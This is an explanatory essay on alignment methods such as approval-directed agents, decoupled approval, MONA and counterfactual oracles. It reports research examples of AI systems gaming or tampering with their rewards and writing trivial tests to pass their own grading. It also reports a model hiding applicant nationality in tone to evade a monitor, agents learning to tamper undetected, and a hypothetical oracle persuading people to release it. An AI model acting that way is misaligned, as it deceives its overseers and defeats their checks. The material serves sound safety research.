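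In a comment on the same page, Ryan Carey accepts the robustness argument for a system that samples from the range of actions people take, but not for one that optimizes, because optimizing finds the bad extremes. Both views are partly right about answers. Arthur could easily predict that Hugh would reject a text urging the reader to stop taking insulin, but Hugh might approve of a carefully sourced text with a slight slant.

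### Byrnes's revision

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, revived the idea in March 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is Christiano's plan for building such agents, in which people use AI systems to help oversee the training of the next ones. Byrnes doubts that IDA would work very well and wants to keep approval-direction without it. He begins with the two difficulties that Demski left open.

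One problem concerns the stand-in for Hugh. A person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful AI would need billions or trillions of evaluations. Its plans would also be in terms that no human could read. The real Hugh can't do these evaluations, so the AI needs a learned substitute for him, and Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from Hugh's. In a question-answering AI, such errors add to Hugh's own. An error of this kind led Meta's chatbot to say needless farewells, and this didn't require any user to be gullible.

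More ratings may not fix this. Demski describes a system that learns what counts as building a bridge from human-labelled examples. The rule "whatever these humans labelled as bridge-building" will always fit the data at least as well as the intended rule, so more labels can't rule it out. There is a similar ambiguity in modelling Hugh's considered judgement, because "what Hugh typed" fits his recorded ratings at least as well as "what Hugh would think if he understood". Demski suggests asking people about invented cases, such as bridges in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This requires the AI to explain its hypotheses in terms they can follow.

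Byrnes's other problem is that the supervisor's understanding limits what the AI can do. An AI that designs advanced nanotechnology might consider trying "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The imagined supervisor has no idea what it means and cannot judge the plan. *Abstract approval-direction* gives a partial answer, using the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh can guide the choice without finding out where the diamond is. He only needs to know what the AI knows, so that he can tell which box is more likely to hold the diamond given that evidence. Christiano considers it an open question whether AI assistants can give Hugh that knowledge. If they can't, Arthur will withhold true answers that Hugh cannot follow, or give them only when they happen to look right to him.

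Byrnes adds an analogy with pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. He would love to have Hugh's approval, and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked. But Alex imagines Hugh's reaction as he plans, and the imagined Hugh is appalled by the idea now. This imagined reaction plays the same role as the present human's judgement in an approval-directed agent, and blocks the same plan. Byrnes traces the feeling to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. He takes the example as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can work this way, although he grants that other motives may outweigh the imagined Hugh's disapproval.

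The analogy supports what was already the proposal's strongest part, the refusal to deceive the overseer for later approval. It is less informative about persuasion within an answer, because people who pride themselves on honesty still choose their most convincing arguments, and an imagined admirer is often easy to satisfy. Byrnes does not know whether the analogy helps with the stand-in or the ceiling.

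Readers questioned Byrnes on both points. One suspected that humans face the same limit, since the most able people tend to go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and seldom into philosophy or long-term strategy. That would weaken the human case as proof that the problem can be solved. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that someone can take pride in acting in a way a cartoon character would approve of, even though that character never evaluated anybody's physics. The reader then asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes left that question open. He said that he has no plan for building such an AI and studies the human case to learn how the mechanism works, as the Wright brothers studied birds without copying them.

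Another reader proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands. Even a new scientific concept must have come from simpler ones, so the AI could lead him through the steps, and he could reject ideas that turned out to be nonsense. He might then be able to judge answers that he couldn't have judged without help. But the AI would be rewarded whenever he seemed to understand, and a clear but false explanation can give that impression as well as a true one.

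## Rating a proposed action separately from the action taken: decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is and is trained to increase the satisfaction it can expect him to report. The assistant may become more useful, but it may also learn to make the user easier to satisfy, by making him more generous with high ratings or by giving him preferences that a few simple rules can meet. The paper's method, developed at DeepMind, brings Christiano's approval-direction into deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network.

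*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls such interference feedback tampering. The paper mentions Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms may already do this by influencing users' emotions to collect more likes.

If the user rated each action before the assistant carried it out, the incentive would disappear, but the assistant would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval is meant to give the same protection without the wait.

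### One action to take and another to ask about

The policy-gradient version of the method repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws an action *a* from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a query *k* from the same policy, independently of *a*. The query is an action for the overseer to judge.
3. The agent reads the overseer's approval of *k*. By then *a* has had its effects, so the recorded number may be wrong.
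4. The algorithm changes the probability of *k* according to that number, and *a* gets neither credit nor blame.

The overseer's approval is meant to account for an action's long-term consequences, so the training itself can be myopic. If the proposed action *k* were always the same as the action taken *a*, this would be ordinary training on approval.

A toy problem from the paper has two actions. The overseer's true approval is 1 for the desired action and 0 for the tampering action, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads next. Under ordinary approval training, the desired action therefore scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, if the agent tampers with probability p on a given step, a query about the desired action scores 1 + 10p on average and a query about tampering scores 10p. The desired action scores 1 higher whatever p is.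 Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled agent preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time in 95 runs, and the ordinary agent did so in none.

Decoupled approval can work even if the overseer doesn't recognize tampering. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of an assistant that proposes to rewrite the file where it stores the user's satisfaction scores. The overseer only has to notice that rewriting the file doesn't help the assistant do its job.

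### Why the tampering cancels

Let δ(s, k) be the overseer's true approval of *k* in state s. Let s′ be the state that follows the agent's action, and let c(s′) be the amount s′ adds to the recorded score. Uesato and colleagues call c(s′) an additive, query-independent corruption. It can depend on what the agent did, but not on what it asked about.

The expression ∇ log π(k | s) gives the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make *k* more probable. Each update moves them in that direction in proportion to the recorded score, so the average update is proportional to

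E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

The corruption separates out in the second line because the agent drew *a* and *k* independently. It disappears in the third because the average of ∇ log π(k | s) is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. The remaining update is the one that uncorrupted approval would have given.

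The cancellation holds only on average. If the agent tampers on a single step, that step still strongly reinforces whatever the agent happened to ask about, and these errors take many steps to balance out.

A version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's approval, needs a further correction. While the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so queries about tampering receive more of the inflated scores. This bias can arise even though the query has no causal influence on the corruption, so a test that looks only for causal paths from the query would miss it. Uesato and colleagues remove the bias by giving larger updates to queries that the policy rarely makes. In the toy problem, the corrected version preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction.

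### Scores that the agent can push around

A companion paper, *REALab* (2020), describes the simulated three-dimensional world used in the main experiments. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks in the room encodes the score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next score, and moving the other corrupts every later score in the episode.

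The agent had to collect apples. Small ones were worth 1 point each, and a large one worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
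|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward it cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent moved the blocks and mostly neglected the apples. Penalizing detected tampering didn't help. The detector had caught every case of tampering when the researchers tried it on a separate standard agent, but the agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

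Switching from long-term reward to myopic approval accounted for most of the improvement, reducing tampering from 78% to 18% with policy gradients. These agents no longer went looking for the blocks, but they still tampered if they came across them on the way to an apple. Decoupling then lowered the rate to 6%, the same as for the agent with a secure reward, which had nothing to gain by moving the blocks.

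In another task, approval agents rarely tampered, whether or not approval was decoupled. The approver in that task had learned to avoid tampering, whereas the approver in the apple task was indifferent to it. Decoupling therefore matters most when the approver fails to penalize tampering. The decoupled agent also reached at least 80% of the approver's own return in all of 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, while the ordinary approval agent did so in only 35% of them.

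All of this approval came from a network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, not from humans. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

Shah also points out that REALab puts the blocks back at the start of each episode, so an agent that tampers while exploring gets accurate scores again later, but a user's changed preferences do not reset. Removing the incentive to tamper stops the agent from repeating it, which is enough if each instance does little harm, but not if a single instance is unacceptable.

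### The extra term for an answer that somebody reads

In REALab, a motor command doesn't affect the overseer when the agent only asks about it. But the overseer has to read an answer to rate it, and reading it affects him, as with Christiano's agent, so the corruption depends on the query.

Take a fixed question, and let δ(k) be the approval that answer *k* would get from an overseer who judged it correctly. Let c(k) be the amount by which reading *k* moves his rating away from that, and c(a) any further shift caused by the answer actually delivered. The average update is now proportional to

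E[(δ(k) + c(k) + c(a)) · ∇ log π(k)]

= E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c(a)] · 0

= ∇E[δ(k)] + ∇E[c(k)]

The last step uses the identity π(k) · ∇ log π(k) = ∇π(k). The delivered answer's influence still cancels, but the gradient of expected c(k) remains and makes persuasive answers more probable.

Decoupling changes little in the used-car example. The asker rates the false reassurance at 0.9 whether he receives it as the answer or judges it separately as a proposal. If his considered approval would equal the accuracy score, reading the answers adds 0.80 to his rating of the pleasing one and takes 0.69 off his rating of the true one. Training uses the same ratings as before and favours the same answer. Hiring a contractor to judge the proposals replaces the asker's errors with the contractor's, so the update still contains an error term.

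If we treat a persuaded overseer as mistaken, c(k) is part of the approval rather than corruption, and the proof holds. But it then guarantees only that training will raise the approval of an overseer who can be persuaded. Uesato and colleagues separately assume that approval is accurate and leave how to obtain accurate approval to future work.

They also acknowledge that the assumption of query-independent corruption is "too strong to hold in many real-world settings". Their counterexample is what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the recorded score specifically for queries about the same action. For example, an assistant might persuade its user to approve of such persuasion. They suspect that decoupled approval can still work if the policy rarely chooses such actions, and that this may explain its success in REALab, where the assumption doesn't strictly hold.

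That hope is reasonable for actions in the world, but not for answers. Suppose that in the toy problem tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering. To get the bonus, the agent must tamper and ask about tampering on the same step. If it tampers with probability p, a query about tampering scores 10p on average, which is less than the desired action's 1 as long as p is below 10%. A persuasive answer worth an extra 10 gets that bonus every time the overseer reads it, even if the system never delivers it to anyone, so its average score is 10 whatever p is. If the starting policy rarely produces such an answer, training will take longer to find it but will still reinforce it.

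### What decoupling protects

Decoupling protects a rating from influences other than the text being rated. Suppose the asker has just read a flattering answer and is in a good mood when he rates a proposal. If the mood raises his rating of every possible proposal equally, the effect cancels out, and the flattering answer gets no credit for it. The same holds for goodwill built up earlier in a conversation.

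The personal assistant might make its user more generous, or it might give him a taste for things that simple rules can meet. The proof covers greater generosity, because that shifts all his ratings alike, but it does not cover the new taste, because that changes which proposals he prefers. Later updates would follow the new taste, even though myopic training gives the earlier action no credit for creating it.

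The protection is more valuable for a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant can hide the errors from a failed software installation, and the rater sees only the log. Under decoupled approval, the overseer would judge the proposal to suppress error messages before seeing any log, and would probably reject it. This depends on an honest description of the proposal, since a written plan can mislead its reader just as an answer can. The overseer also has to predict the consequences of an action that nobody has taken, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may be harder than rating what happened.

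Some assumption about corruption is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn from the scores if tampering could replace them all with the same constant. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues posted drafts of the work on LessWrong before publication, and one reader there was nervous about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is".

Later research on learning from corrupted feedback often assumes instead that the total amount of corruption is limited. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options while an adversary distorts the rewards. The distortion may differ between options, which query-independence forbids, but its total over training is limited. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows an adversary to see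 each human label and then flip it, up to a maximum number of flips. Neither limit suits persuasive answers, because they distort the rating every time somebody reads them, so the total distortion grows for as long as training continues.

Nobody appears to have extended the proof for decoupled approval to corruption that depends on the query. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) still describes decoupled approval as needing stronger assumptions than its own form of myopic approval. That form also leaves the AI an incentive to influence the rater's judgement of the present answer.

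## Scoring one answer at a time: myopic approval

Most of the improvement in REALab came from scoring each action by itself, not from decoupling. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a method based on this kind of scoring and has been applied to language models. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in January 2025.

The MONA paper divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high score. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, all of them necessary for the high score. Telling the man with the knocking car that the noise is normal is a single-step hack. Convincing him today that garages always exaggerate, so that he will believe a false answer tomorrow, is a multi-step hack. MONA aims to prevent only the multi-step kind.

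### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

At step i of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_i that maximizes

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j)], summed over the later steps j = i+1, …, T

Here s_i is the situation, r is the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and maximizes

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The system can still learn actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

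Suppose the system adds an irrelevant remark about greedy garages to its answer about the car. The remark lowers today's rating by 0.05, but the asker stops seeking second opinions and rates each of the next ten answers 0.02 higher. With these invented numbers and γ = 1, ordinary training credits the remark with −0.05 + 10 · 0.02 = +0.15 and makes it more common. MONA uses only the −0.05, so it makes the remark rarer, unless the overseer expects the remark to be useful.

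Farquhar and colleagues prove a general result using the control incentives that Everitt and colleagues defined. For their theorem, let s_i be the situation that action a_i produces:

- When an ordinary agent chooses a_i, it has a control incentive over every situation and reward from then on: s_i, …, s_T and r_i, …, r_T.
- A MONA agent has a control incentive over s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but not over s_{i+1}, …, s_T or r_{i+1}, …, r_T.

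The proof traces paths in the causal diagram. Under ordinary training, a path runs from a_i through s_i and the situations after it to every later reward. Under MONA, later rewards still occur but are not used to train a_i, so the agent has nothing to gain through that path.

For a question-answering AI rated by its asker, s_i includes the asker's state of mind after reading the answer. His opinion of that answer still affects the reward, but his later trust, habits and questions do not. The system therefore no longer has an incentive to prepare him for later questions, but it still has one to persuade him now. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in single responses.

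This limit matters because much chatbot training is already myopic. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, described current RLHF as "kind of MONA already" because it typically optimizes a single response. InstructGPT's training and Meta's reward for hearts both worked this way. For such systems, MONA adds little and is mainly a reason not to extend their training over whole conversations or long tasks.

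### Tests that no program could fail

The main experiment lets an AI influence its own evaluation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's score counted ten times as much as the tests' score, and each character of code subtracted 0.002 points. Because Gemini could already program well, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

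Ordinary training and MONA used exactly the same scores. The only difference was whether the program's score also rewarded the earlier choice of tests.

Both versions improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps. After about 500 steps, the ordinary version typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA version's program sorted the list. Both programs pass the trivial test, but the wrong one is eight characters shorter, so the length penalty gives it a score 0.016 points higher. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary version earned higher recorded scores on average, while the MONA version did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

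Filan asked why the MONA version did not write trivial tests too, since they were correct and should have scored as well as thorough ones. Lindner thought the grading model probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being told to. The team had not tried a grader that considered only correctness. If Lindner was right, MONA needed a grader that scored trivial tests slightly lower, but the grader did not have to recognize them as a way to earn more reward in the second step. The same grader did not prevent trivial tests in ordinary training, where they brought a much larger reward in that step.

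Some programs also used a single-step hack, listing the expected output for each test, which the researchers used the length penalty to discourage. MONA doesn't protect against such hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and prevent them more easily than multi-step ones. That is more plausible for code than for persuasion, because a rater who has been persuaded doesn't notice a fault.

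### Blocking the camera

Their third test environment is a small grid world. (The second, on loan applications, is relevant to how to construct the approval.) An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Even if this takes all 50 moves allowed, the agent earns 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, whereas a single box earns less than 1.

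For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that pushes in one box and stops. Heath (2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*) took the final results in the first two rows of this table from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and added the third row.

| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
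| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

MONA can also remove cheating after an agent has learned it. When Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, training it with MONA led it to push in one box instead. They also found that agents cheated more often when they optimized more steps ahead, but that when the approval contained a lot of random error, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

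Heath's March 2026 addition tests a more realistic kind of approval. No developer can calculate the true usefulness of an answer, so a question-answering AI would need an approval model that learns from examples. In Heath's version, one classifier predicts the probability that a move belongs to the intended behaviour, and another predicts the probability that it belongs to the cheating strategy. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

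The agent never cheated, but it rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It does show that replacing exact approval with a learned version can reduce performance substantially, at least in short training.

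### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer's forecast protects against multi-step hacks only if it does not use the action's real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with invented loan applications. Gemini summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

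Ordinary training pushed the score above that limit. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries, but the model had learned to convey it through tone, describing English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones. Under MONA, the score stayed near 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application made little difference to the decision.

The researchers then changed only the source of the approval. A fixed model made a decision from each summary, and the decision's result became the summary's score. Training was still myopic, but the model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone.

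A developer could improve ratings of advice by asking people to rate an answer a month later, once they know how it turned out. But if those ratings are used to reward the original answer, it can earn reward through any effect it had on the asker during the month, including making him easier to please. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar objection to a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing raters simulated outcomes. Seeing an outcome can help a rater recognize a pleasing falsehood, but it also gives the system an incentive to influence what she will see.

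In the safest form of approval on their list, the overseer predicts whether the action would help her complete the task herself. This is restrictive, because she may recognize a good plan that she could not carry out. In most of their experiments with language models, the rater instead judges how useful the action looks, without seeing what follows. They consider a prediction market riskier. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why.

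### Persuasion without planning

A system can become more persuasive without planning. Suppose an answer's rating is R = Q + P, where Q is the answer's quality and P is its persuasiveness, the amount by which its wording moves the rating away from what its quality deserves. Across possible answers, let Q and P be independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and σ, respectively. A program draws 100 answers independently and keeps the one with the highest rating.

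The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of R is √(1 + σ²). Quality and persuasiveness share the increase in proportion to their variances, so for the chosen answer

average Q = 2.51 / √(1 + σ²)

average P = 2.51 · σ² / √(1 + σ²)

| Spread of persuasiveness, σ | Average quality | Average persuasiveness |
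|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

These figures are in standard deviations of quality. If persuasiveness varies twice as much as quality, choosing the best-rated answer raises persuasiveness four times as much as it raises quality. The program only compares 100 numbers and has no model of the reader. Each answer is a single step, so MONA would not change the result.

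RLHF divides its effect between quality and persuasiveness in the same way. Under the reweighting formula, training with strength β raises average quality by β and average persuasiveness by β·σ².

This calculation assumes that persuasive answers are no worse than others on average, so selecting on ratings always improves quality. If the most persuasive answers tend to be comforting falsehoods, that assumption fails and quality can fall. With σ = 2 and a correlation of −0.6 between quality and persuasiveness, the best-rated of 100 answers is about 0.31 standard deviations worse than an average one, while persuasiveness still rises by about 4.4. Selecting on ratings lowers quality whenever the correlation is below −1/σ. Making raters harder to persuade would reduce σ, but shortening the system's horizon would not change it.

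### Ngo's objections and the replies

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that myopic training demands more of supervisors and has no clear safety benefit. A supervisor who trains a Go program ordinarily only needs to know who won, but one who trains it myopically has to judge how good each move is before the game ends. Ngo also noted that a speech is easier to judge after hearing the audience's reaction, and an email is easier to judge once a reply arrives.

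Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can limit an agent's performance. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a brilliant move that experts at first took for a mistake, and they think a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for today's. Filan is less sure about the example, because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested measuring the loss in performance by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it could surpass the amateur.

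Ngo also argued that myopic training need not produce a system that thinks myopically. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, one can define an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Under this reward, M(s, a) is exactly the best long-run total an agent can get after taking action a. Ordinary training on R and myopic training on M therefore have the same ideal policy, as long as the agent cannot interfere with the training itself. In both cases, a system might do best by reasoning about distant consequences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a related conclusion in his report on AIs that might fake good behaviour in training. He thinks that short training episodes can also make goals reaching beyond the episode more likely if they aim to produce long-term optimization.

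Ngo's example of manipulation is an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, planning a bestseller that contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda influences her, and she approves of the paragraph that leads to it. Ngo argues that if she cannot imagine that much detail, she cannot properly reward other complicated plans either.

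Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training does not ensure myopic thinking. He still defended training on approval, arguing that a small error in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small error in approval rarely does, because a supervisor will disapprove of the catastrophic step when she sees it. Ngo answered that a supervisor who can recognize such a step could also penalize it under ordinary training. Shah suggested that she could watch the whole sequence before approving each action, which would reduce the disadvantage of training on approval. Ngo objected that if the actions had manipulated her by the end, she would approve of all of them. The loan experiment supports Ngo here, since the multi-step hack returned when approval was based on outcomes.

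Lindner replied to the example of the novel that a manipulative policy can be optimal under myopic training and still be unlikely to emerge. Training reinforces the opening move only if that move already scores better than an honest one, and the opening of a scheme usually looks odd or useless to someone who doesn't know the rest. Filan pointed out that this argument fails if the overseer predicts the good result without seeing how the system will get it. She would give the scheme no credit if she foresaw none of it, and would reject it if she foresaw it all. Lindner agreed, but he expects such partial foresight to be uncommon when a person thinks through the consequences herself.

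Ngo's point about the drawbacks of myopic approval applies less to question answering, because a rater can often check an answer without waiting to see its effects. He said his post was about agents that act in the world rather than ones trained only to produce language. But the safety benefit is also smaller for question answering, because an AI can often mislead its rater within a single answer.

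### Long conversations, companions and tutors

How much MONA protects an asker depends on what the developer counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues say a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response it could react to. They give a single turn of dialogue as a natural example, so a chat of many turns has many steps. But a developer who trains every answer on the total of the ratings in a chat has effectively made the whole chat one step. The remark about greedy garages then raises the total if at least three more answers follow in the same chat, since 3 · 0.02 is more than 0.05. Training ignores only the remark's effects on later chats.

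Lindner recommends making each step as long as possible without letting the model cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people cannot undo within it. Filan observed that an AI may need very little time to corrupt its overseer through something like sycophancy. The experiments by Williams and colleagues are consistent with this, since their chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users in conversations of one or two turns.

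A companion chatbot, which offers friendship or romance over months, has more opportunity to influence its user gradually. Scoring each message separately removes the reward for deliberately making the user dependent. But if lonely users rate possessive or flattering messages highly, training reinforces those messages, and dependence can still develop as a by-product.

Heath discusses a similar case, in which a recommendation system gradually changes what its users like. He regards this as multi-step reward hacking and thinks a short horizon is well suited to preventing it, but he thinks it is hard to construct approval that reflects "genuine user value" rather than engagement. A developer could not use return visits as the approval, because they are an observed outcome and would restore the long-term incentive. Someone would instead have to forecast how each message will affect the user's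 life. The user may not be the best forecaster, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the advice that made them less willing to repair their relationships.

A tutor, by contrast, is supposed to have a lasting effect on what the pupil believes. Good teaching may require an exercise that the pupil dislikes today but benefits from next month. If the pupil supplies the approval, myopic training discourages the exercise. An experienced teacher could approve it because she expects it to help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly optimized MONA system does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the result the expert would achieve by taking over after that step. It could do better than her, since she may recognize a better exercise than she would have devised.

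However, the tutor would not learn a teaching method whose benefits no teacher could foresee. Training it on pupils' later exam results might reveal such methods, but would also give it an incentive to influence everything that affects those results, including whether pupils neglect topics that are not on the exam.

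## Scoring only the answers nobody reads: the counterfactual oracle

A tutor rewarded for students' exam results gains by influencing them, even though they are facts rather than opinions. A question-answering AI rewarded for accuracy has the same incentive when its answer can change the fact it is about. For example, a published forecast of a bank run can affect whether the run happens.

### How a forecaster gains by steering its readers

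Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for such a bank. A newspaper's AI announces a probability p of a run, readers react, and the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true in the sense that f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and use them as the standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on them.

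Suppose the newspaper scores the AI by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) · (1 − f(p))

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the actual probability, and the second how unpredictable the outcome is. If nobody reads the forecast, f is a constant, and the AI can only reduce the first term, by reporting what it believes. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects its best score from reporting its true belief, and squared error is proper in this sense. When people do read the forecast, the AI can also reduce the second term by making the outcome easier to predict. Putting four forecasts into the formula gives these results:

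| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run almost certain. A forecast of 10% would also be accurate, and the bank would probably survive. This incentive to control readers arises even if nobody likes or approves of the forecast.

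### Hiding the answers that count

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the incentive by scoring only answers that nobody reads. They call the design a counterfactual oracle. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible message would persuade people to release it, and release would bring it the maximum reward. Each episode has four steps:

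1. People ask about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives an answer o.
3. With a small probability, an erasure occurs. Nobody ever sees o, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F, scores the answer and ends the episode.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read o.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². With that rule, the expected reward is

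E[R] = −P(E) · [(o − E[F | E])² + Var(F | E)]

The oracle can't affect the probability of an erasure, P(E). It also can't affect the variance of F in that case, because nobody reads o and so o can't influence F. The best answer is therefore o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given an erasure. The oracle gains no reward by writing a message to persuade people to release it, because nobody sees the message after an erasure, and without an erasure the episode ends with zero reward before anyone reads it.

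Two papers analyze the counterfactual oracle with causal diagrams and describe its incentives slightly differently. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies vanishes, because the world in which people read the answer no longer affects the reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes an oracle that switches between a read mode, where the reward is always zero, and a reward mode, where nobody reads the answer. In reward mode the oracle still has an incentive to influence the world but cannot do so. The second description makes it clearer that the protection depends on hiding the answer completely.

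### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn profits p of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a company's forecast o, investors and customers react to it, and the company's profit becomes 0.7p + 0.6o. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them.

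For the company with p = 6, the counterfactual answer is 6. Once people read it, the company earns 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · 6 = 7.8. An oracle trained by squared error on answers that people read would be pushed toward a forecast that comes true, which here is 10.5, the solution of o = 4.2 + 0.6o. The 10.5 is calculated from the formula, since Armstrong and O'Rourke did not train such an oracle.

In the experiment, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not. Every published forecast is too low by 0.3p, so if people ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error should level off at about 19. The network had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, while its readers wanted to know what would happen once they had read it. The network was far too simple to plan or persuade, so the experiment illustrates the design's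 loss of accuracy but doesn't test its safety.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that −(F − o)² and 2oF − o² differ only by F², which the oracle can't influence in an erasure, so both rules favour the same answer there. When forecasts are published, they can affect F, and the two rules can favour different answers. For the company with p = 6, the second rule gives 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as o rises, so an oracle scored this way would forecast ever larger profits.

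### Which questions it can answer

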